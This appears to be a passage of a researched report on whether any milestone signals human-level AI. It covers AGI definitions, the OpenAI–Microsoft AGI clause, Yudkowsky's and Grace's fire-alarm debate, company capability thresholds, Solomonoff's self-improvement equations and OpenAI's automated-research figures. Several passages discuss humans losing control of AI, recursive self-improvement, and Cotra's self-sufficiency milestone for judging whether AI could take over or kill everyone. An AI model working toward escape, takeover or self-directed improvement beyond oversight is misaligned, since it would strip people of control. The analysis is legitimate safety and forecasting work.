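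- Definitions based on internal workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, require observations that nobody knows how to make.
- Definitions based on behavior turn into benchmarks, and developers can build systems that score well on benchmarks without being much use elsewhere.

They concluded that people could call a system AGI only in retrospect. In 2026 some writers who believed that AGI had arrived had trouble saying when. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, wrote that nobody will ever know exactly when it happened. A forum post, *AGI is Here*, suggests that people should perhaps have declared AGI earlier, for one of three products it names. These examples give the conclusion only modest support, because both use loose definitions of AGI. By a stricter classification that Todd discusses, current systems are "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent"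 AGI, so the date is still in the future.

Slow adoption, however, does not answer Kruel's question about when machines would reach human level. Suppose that AI became able to do 80% of human jobs in 2030 but was doing only a tenth of them in 2040. The economy might have changed little by then, but AI would have met Nilsson's definition in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would resist separating ability from adoption so neatly, because they think that whether a machine can do a job depends partly on its surroundings and on what people permit. That is a fair point about the medical researcher, but people routinely judge ability apart from permission, as when they consider a newly qualified surgeon able to operate before any hospital has offered her a job.

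In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor stated the thesis more plainly in the same newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This makes the thesis slow to test, because only evidence about adoption can count against it. They also described plans for an early warning system to show when AI agents cross capability thresholds that they regard as necessary, but not always sufficient, for large effects in particular fields. So they accept that thresholds exist but deny that crossing one brings sudden change.

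Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed little since. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again expected AI's effects to take decades, not months or years. *At a glance*, an index of the pair's essays, still lists *AGI is not a milestone* among the foundational ones. Its newer entries include a June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) told researchers that no milestone in a laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work". He expects the wider framework to hold unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

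### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on whether AGI is an event, though most arguments about that question have no practical consequences.

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it and would become its preferred partner for selling some of its "pre-AGI technologies". AGI was therefore the limit of what Microsoft could license. The announcement described AGI as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The contract used a different definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), that wording became public in 2026, when the contract was an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's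 chief executive, Sam Altman.

In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had left it to the six members of its nonprofit board to decide when a system met the definition of AGI. Earlier that year, in a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI had called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". The company thus saw AGI as a point on a continuum but still held that its board could tell when a system had reached it.

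Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft then tied AGI to profit in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, though it is far easier to check. A company could make $100 billion from a narrow product, and a human-level AI might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

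OpenAI still had the sole right to declare AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely on the strength of one impressive model. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Several things depended on AGI under these terms:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would last until AGI.
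- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came earlier, so reaching AGI mattered less than before. OpenAI published the same revenue terms on its own site. Microsoft's announcement did not describe any test for the panel to apply, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide. That August, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted.

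In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They later changed the terms that depended on that definition and process. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The same wording appears on OpenAI's site.

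Willison and the technology site The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The companies' statements support this for the license and the payments, which now depend on dates instead of the event. But Microsoft did not announce that it had deleted the clause, and its April statement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. For the research methods, the clause's removal is therefore only a reasonable inference.

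The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor on observability. Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a verbal definition, a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel of experts, and then settled for fixed dates. The evidence is limited, though, because the companies had opposite interests in an early declaration and might have distrusted each other's judgment even about a much clearer event. OpenAI also gained something unrelated in April, the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. And the clause concerned a test of whether human-level intelligence had arrived, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether a sign could show that it is near.

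Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had been reached, but his remark did not affect the license or the payments. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, and the revenue sharing would have ended if the panel agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that such a declaration would have no practical implications. Microsoft and OpenAI made this largely true for themselves in April 2026 by rewriting their contract.

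### Gradual progress can be fast

Hayes calls progress "slow but steady", but steady progress can also be fast. A quantity that doubles every six months never jumps, but after five years it is about a thousand times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor signed a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Those three also expect continuous progress, but they think it will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. In November 2025 their median dates for what they call strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, also by the scenario's writers, predicted that a loop of self-improvement would begin within 2 to 10 years and would make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the limits of AI irrelevant.

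This objection is serious for Hayes, whose answer gives no reason to think that steady progress must be slow. It has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view does not depend on slow progress in the laboratory.

A different objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that gradual progress can cross a threshold that matters, even if the final step is no larger than the ones before it. They argue that when machines take over some tasks, people move to others that machines cannot yet do. This works as long as such tasks exist and people learn them faster than machines. In the joint statement, strong AGI means systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Such a system could also learn the task a worker moved to. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

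They think nobody will produce strong AGI in a laboratory by making today's models larger, because building it will require feedback from use in the real world, which will limit the pace. *AI 2027* describes current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and predicts that research will speed up dramatically. So the two sides disagree less about whether a threshold exists than about whether developers can reach it without decades of trial and error outside the laboratory.

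Narayanan and Kapoor respond separately to the fear that humans will reach a point where they lose control. They distinguish capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. People can keep a very capable system under supervision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to do so. But their view that change is gradual creates a difficulty, because if firms hand over authority one small decision at a time, there may never be an obvious moment to refuse.

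In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made one exception, for recursive self-improvement. They conceded that they could be wrong about it and that it might cause some sudden effects, and they called for early warning systems to detect it. They thought definitions of AGI would not help with this, because AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive self-improvement.

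## The view that no sign will be agreed on in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor's early warning systems would help only if people recognized the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2017 essay that people would not recognize one, because AGI has no "fire alarm". He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would convince everyone that AGI was close. He was replying to people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and who expected to know when the time came.

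### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups made up of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

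If each of the three students in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as people were when alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or about 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Yudkowsky attributed the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person tries to seem calm while checking how the others react. They all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

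Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because it creates common knowledge, rather than because it is good evidence of a fire. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, and he thought smoke coming from under a door was stronger evidence. Yet people who hesitate over smoke will walk out when an alarm rings.

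He thought many people who said they were too uncertain about AGI to act were in the same position as the students. As a test, he suggested imagining that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on what to do about it. If someone would be comfortable acting in that world, with the same odds, then uncertainty about AGI is not holding them back now.

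### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

The essay claims both that no sign will show even a well-informed observer how much time is left and that no sign will persuade everybody. Kruel's question depends only on the first claim, since a milestone could be reliable even if most people ignored it.

Yudkowsky supported the first claim partly with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts make such mistakes. Fermi's estimate also left a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, which is enough to justify some preparation. Yudkowsky's point was narrower,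 though: researchers who cannot see how to do something tend to say "fifty years" whether the true figure is fifty or two, so their estimate is little help to anyone else.

Outsiders are even less able to see an invention coming, because its date depends on the people who know the most. Three months before his reactor worked, Fermi knew how to build it, while physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades away. This example weakens the first claim a little, because there were signs that insiders could read.

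Yudkowsky also thought researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their current work felt, even though their tools were improving quickly. He asked on Twitter how long it took for the hardest things the whole field could do with neural networks to become a week's work for one graduate student. The most common answer was five years.

Impressive results are also hard to interpret, because either AI has advanced a long way or the task was easier than it looked. Often the task was easier, since the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people had expected a computer to need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were hard to apply to anything else. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was different because its methods were fairly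 general, and he took it as real evidence of progress. He still could not say whether it put AGI ten years away, because he wrote that knowing this would require statistics from a thousand Earths.

### Two feats that AI was not supposed to manage

At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." Programs at the time got between 50% and 60% of the schemas right, not much better than guessing, and the panelist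 who named them said programs would not reach 80% to 90% within two years.

A new method soon reached about 70%. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, after the two-year deadline. The forecast was correct, but it would have failed with a slightly later deadline. The dishwasher forecast was also correct, since no robot could do that job reliably in ordinary kitchens by then.

Yudkowsky cared more about the panel's silence than about its answers. He argued that anyone who knows what AI cannot do in ten years should have a ready list of things it cannot do in two. This is a fair criticism of the panel's confidence, but the two people who did make forecasts were both right. That suggests experts can predict some of AI's limits a short time ahead, though two forecasts are too few to measure how accurate they are.

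His reading of the survey by Grace and colleagues is less convincing. He thought respondents gave such different dates for automating all tasks and all occupations because they were saying what sounded respectable. But respondents asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, and they may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations than for any of those jobs.

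### How the prediction has held up

Yudkowsky predicted that disagreement would last almost until AGI arrived. He wrote that skeptics would still point out near the end that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027*.

The essay was less accurate about embarrassment. Yudkowsky expected people to feel free to say that AGI was ten years away only when the signs were blatant and very little time remained. Demis Hassabis has kept his standing in the field despite his five-year forecast. Unless AGI really is almost here, the fear of looking foolish deters people less than Yudkowsky assumed.

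He made one exception to his prediction, for an AGI that was already running. Even that may not produce agreement, since Jensen Huang's and Greg Brockman's statements that AGI had arrived did not. But they may have been wrong, in which case the exception remains untested.

### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who led the 2017 survey, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. In her reply, Grace (2021) argued that people rarely get the kind of fire alarm he described for any danger, including fires, and that they usually escape without one.

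Grace pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, but the people sitting among actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily once someone in a safety vest told them to. Grace concluded that alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and, in a dormitory or a school, come with an authority who insists that everyone leave. They also give nervous people something other than their own nerves to cite as a reason for leaving. Two films are weak evidence of how people usually behave, but they show that people don't always feel free to leave when an alarm rings.

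Grace thought concern normally spreads by degrees. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs the air, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing, and the first person to walk out makes it easier for the second. Her examples from outside the laboratory follow this pattern:

- **The ozone layer.** A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led several countries to ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage it. Smaller groups of scientists were already worried and investigating.
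- **Recombinant DNA.** A few researchers became concerned about experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end.
- **Covid-19.** Many people took precautions even though there was probably never near-universal agreement about how much caution was right.

The bombing of Hiroshima is the closest thing to an alarm on her list. Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki, so even an unmistakable event did not produce an immediate, agreed response.

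Grace also questioned what the smoke experiment shows. The students who stayed said they had decided that it was not a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking foolish. Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been fooling themselves, but two calm companions are also some evidence that a room is safe. Grace noticed the same reluctance to act in situations without danger, such as correcting a professor's equation in front of a class, so it may be about standing out in general.

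Grace's cases show that people can act on a risk before they agree about it, but not that they act in time, and she admitted that the usual process did not look obviously adequate for AI. Examples like hers also favor her side, because people remember the warnings that somebody eventually heeded.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree less on Kruel's question than they seem to. Grace was agnostic about whether an alarm for AGI would ever come, and she named no milestone of her own. Without an alarm, Yudkowsky wanted people to start work immediately, while Grace wanted them to keep weighing the evidence and to correct for the pressure to seem relaxed.

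People can also decide in advance what would change their own minds. In *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a forum post from 2026, a software engineer who had considered raising the alarm three years earlier decided it was time to do so. The reasons include an instruction at work to stop writing code by hand, a developer's decision to withhold a leading model in part because it was dangerous, and an AI's solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Such a decision can be sensible for the person who makes it, but other people learned of the same events and did not reach the same conclusion, as Yudkowsky predicted.

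### Building a warning sign

Grace remarked that fire alarms exist because people built them. Somebody chose how much smoke should set one off, and somebody taught everyone else what the noise means. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to build warning signs for AI. They called the signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

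1. **Collect milestones.** Researchers interview or survey experts from several fields, such as machine learning, developmental psychology and animal cognition. They do not ask directly what would lead to human-level AI, because nobody is an expert on that. They ask machine-learning specialists about the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists about the human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone, reached when someone overcomes it.
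2. **Map the dependencies.** The experts draw a diagram with arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate diagrams and merge them in a guided discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. **Pick the canaries.** These are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, because they open the way to many others, and the bottlenecks, which block something important until someone achieves them.

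The method suits Nilsson's view that human-level AI needs many technologies. Someone who accepts this view has no reason to treat them all as equally informative, and the diagram shows which ones the others depend on most.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on HLMI, which they defined less strictly than Grace and colleagues had, as performing as well as an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically useful work requires. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, and the two researchers used the experts' answers to draw a map and pick three canaries. The first was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts can be separated and recombined, so that a system can keep track of who did what to whom. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the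 ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as other people's intentions.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves as an illustration, without the expert discussion that is supposed to make the map reliable, and they called the result far from definitive. They also noted that a new arrow could turn a different milestone into a canary.

Later events show that such a map is hard to use. Cremer and Whittlestone expected mathematical reasoning to depend on the first canary. AI is now very good at mathematics, but that alone does not show whether it has acquired that kind of representation or did not need it. Flexible memory is still a plausible sign to watch for, since memory remained a weak point of the systems evaluated in 2025.

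Cremer and Whittlestone also gave no lead times for their canaries, leaving later researchers to add timescales to the maps. Without an estimate, a canary is not yet the milestone that Kruel asked for. The method assumes some delay between a canary and the event it warns of, but Cremer and Whittlestone accepted that in some cases progress might be very rapid once AI reached a canary. Yudkowsky, who has long disagreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how abrupt the final stages will be, would expect little delay.

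Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone proposed an alarm, the next person to propose one would say something completely different. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published his own canaries a year before Cremer and Whittlestone published theirs. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, Etzioni's were the automatic formulation of learning problems, fully autonomous driving and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. None of them is on Cremer and Whittlestone's list. Chatbots now answer complex queries, but their arrival did not settle whether AGI was near.

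### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have gone further and committed to act on their warning signs. A company's safety framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar ones, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

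Most of these thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, and a model could cross one and still be far from human-level AI. They are still a demanding test of Yudkowsky's view, because agreement should be easier here than for AGI. The company writes the threshold down beforehand and can examine the model as closely as it likes.

Anthropic also hoped for agreement outside the company. Anthropic (2026) later explained that if a model became able to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company planned to add safeguards and use its evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. The threshold would then have worked as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense.

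The first major test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) of its safeguards policy. All its earlier models had been at the less strict ASL-2. ASL-3 is meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. Its policy required the higher level unless the company had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and also allowed it to be more careful than necessary.

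Anthropic had prepared for the decision and was not reacting suddenly to one test result. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparations that began because the company thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold, although its current model had not. The decision did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched alongside Opus 4 and kept at ASL-2.

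So Anthropic acted on the threshold even though nobody had shown that a model had crossed it. This fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic's managers had the authority to decide and a rule for what to do when they were unsure. No one has that kind of authority over all the companies and governments that would have to respond to AGI.

The thresholds had much less effect outside the company. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it reported that they had produced only a little of the consensus it had hoped for. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was biology, where the models passed most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were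 also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it a plan of action and not a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. GovAI was more sympathetic, and thought being honest about constraints was better than retaining promises that a company would not follow in practice. Both points have merit. Nobody could have written good thresholds in 2023 for the models of 2026, but a threshold is a weaker public signal if the company can redefine it as its models approach it.

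Anthropic has redefined several of its thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, the fifth version of the year. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

By September Anthropic had two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the model had crossed the first because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it had not crossed the second, which requires a model to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

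In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the second threshold for their successor, Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz agreed. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he complained that the company had not specified what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to write reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but readers were not told how high the number would have to go.

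The threshold closest to Kruel's question concerns AI research. In February Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. In April it clarified that when its policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

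In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed with that decision. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considered the two models reasonably close in capability. If the threshold is a doubling, as in the April wording, 1.9 is just below it and 3 is well above it.

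## The view that the sign to watch is AI doing AI research

The threshold that Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed about concerns AI that does AI research, which could be a cause of human-level AI as well as a sign of it. Such a machine brings the date of human-level AI forward, whereas holding a Turing test has no effect on that date.

That also makes the lead time easier to estimate, because someone who can describe how automated research would speed up later progress can calculate how long the rest should take. Ray Solomonoff, who spent his career on the mathematics of learning from data, attempted this calculation a quarter-century before Kruel's interviews.

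### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed one past milestone and six future ones.

| Milestone | Achievement | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth that began modern AI research | Already past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 to 10 years after B |
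| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | As little as 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a human in its own fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | Machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

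The step from C and D to E is close to what Kruel asked for. Solomonoff expected machines to reach human-level ability in mathematics and science only a few years after they could improve themselves and read English, and Kruel's later wording set a similar end point.

The order of the list has held up less well. Solomonoff thought B, a general theory of problem solving, was the most critical bottleneck. Nobody has such a theory, but language models can now read almost any English text and do research-level mathematics. He allowed that something superficially like E could be built without the theory. In 1985 that meant combining many expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge, and he suspected that this approach would have serious limits.

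Solomonoff's argument about what follows E depends on copying. Training the first machine would cost a great deal, but transferring its memory to a second would cost very little. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. The copies would help make computers cheaper, and the same budget would then buy more copies. He described this with two equations:

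dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on machines, in units where R = 1 buys the equivalent of the human community in a year at the starting price. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Once machines had doubled the size of the community, the next doubling of x would take two years.

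Together, the equations give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because growth depends on the square of c, c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years with R at 0.1, which Solomonoff thought would cost $10 million a year by about 2025. It takes less than five years with R at 1, and a little over 21 with R at 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the progress comes from the machines' own research.

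Solomonoff thought the equations would break down as the infinity approached, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in technologies not yet discovered.

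### Current versions

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, divides Solomonoff's step from one machine to a research community into stages. The first is an automated coder, which could do all the programming at a leading AI company. A later stage is an automated researcher, which could also choose experiments and interpret the results, so the company would no longer need people for research. The time between these two stages depends largely on how quickly machines acquire what researchers call taste, the ability to recognize an idea worth testing.

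In 2026 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, recommended dropping the term AGI and naming specific milestones instead. Toner thought the term had been useful while every definition of it was far out of reach. By 2026 AI had met some definitions and was well short of others, so people using the term could mean completely different things. Toner advised anyone who expects AI to change the world abruptly to name the milestone that will trigger the change and explain why. One example Toner gave is fully automated AI research, because it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly and repeatedly improves AI. Another is AI as adaptable as humans, because it could lead to permanent mass unemployment.

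People who give this advice accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI as a milestone, but they still think some milestones matter. Their view also gives critics a definite claim to dispute, since critics can accept that AI will automate AI research and still deny that an explosion will follow.

A third example on Toner's list is self-sufficient AI. The idea comes from a post that Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence at New Year 2026. Cotra defined it as a population of AI systems that, together with the robots, chip factories and power stations they depend on, could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to mine quartz, make chips from it, repair the power grid and eventually find substitutes for whatever ran out.

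Self-sufficient AI would already be human-level by most definitions, so it would come too late to serve as Kruel's advance sign. Cotra chose this milestone for another purpose, to judge whether AI could take over the world. Self-sufficiency matters here because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself.

The milestone depends on what people deploy as well as on what AI can do. If humans went on building power stations by hand, a capable AI population might still fail Cotra's test. Cotra expected this delay to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades, would disagree, so the milestone reveals a real difference between the two sides.

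### The feedback loop

The argument that automated research speeds up progress has four steps:

1. A company uses AI systems to do some of its research.
2. The research produces systems that are more capable or cheaper to run.
3. The company puts those systems to work on research, and so gets more done with the same computers.
4. The next improvement arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.

The fourth step does not necessarily follow, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to increase research output by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

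Suppose AI does all the research, and each improvement doubles the amount of research that a company can do on its computers in a given time. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes only 75% as long. If the first took 12 months, the second would take 9 and the third less than 7, and the whole series, however long, would fit into four years. If each improvement takes three times as much work as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down even though AI was still doing all the research.

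Solomonoff's second equation assumes the most favorable case, in which every doubling takes the same amount of work no matter how many came before. Economists are still studying which case is realistic. In July 2026 METR published a summary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* noted that some economic models imply that many years of progress at the current rate would take only months.

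As long as people do part of the research, their part limits how fast it can go. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast. This calculation assumes that research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. That assumption is too strict, because a researcher with unlimited code would probably find ways to use more of it and less of something else.

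Computing power could limit the loop even after people were no longer needed. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model, and if the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much computing power to work with. The AI researchers also need chips to run on. Choosing experiments more carefully would reduce the number needed, but some would still have to be run. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the lower figure for computing power is what one would expect if chips were scarcer than staff.

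To lead to human-level AI, faster AI research must also supply the abilities that machines lack. This research gets rapid feedback where a computer can check the result, so automated researchers might make models much better at programming long before they build one that can manage a shop for a year.

### OpenAI's figures

The Information reported that in fall 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do research at an intern's level by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still aimed to have an automated AI researcher, working under human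 supervision, by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for each day of human work. But very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. To estimate how often the agents succeeded, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine their sessions and leave out those with an uncertain outcome. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

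OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 18 estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, so by October the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own work was roughly two to four hours.

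Success depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reported success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. These environments and the systems that run finished models are large parts of AI development, so the average conceals weaknesses that matter for the loop.

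OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures overstate the agents' improvement if researchers had learned to delegate what agents do well, and understate it if they had begun delegating more ambitious tasks.

The agents also still contributed few of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. This evidence is thin, but it concerns taste, the ability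 that separates an automated coder from an automated researcher.

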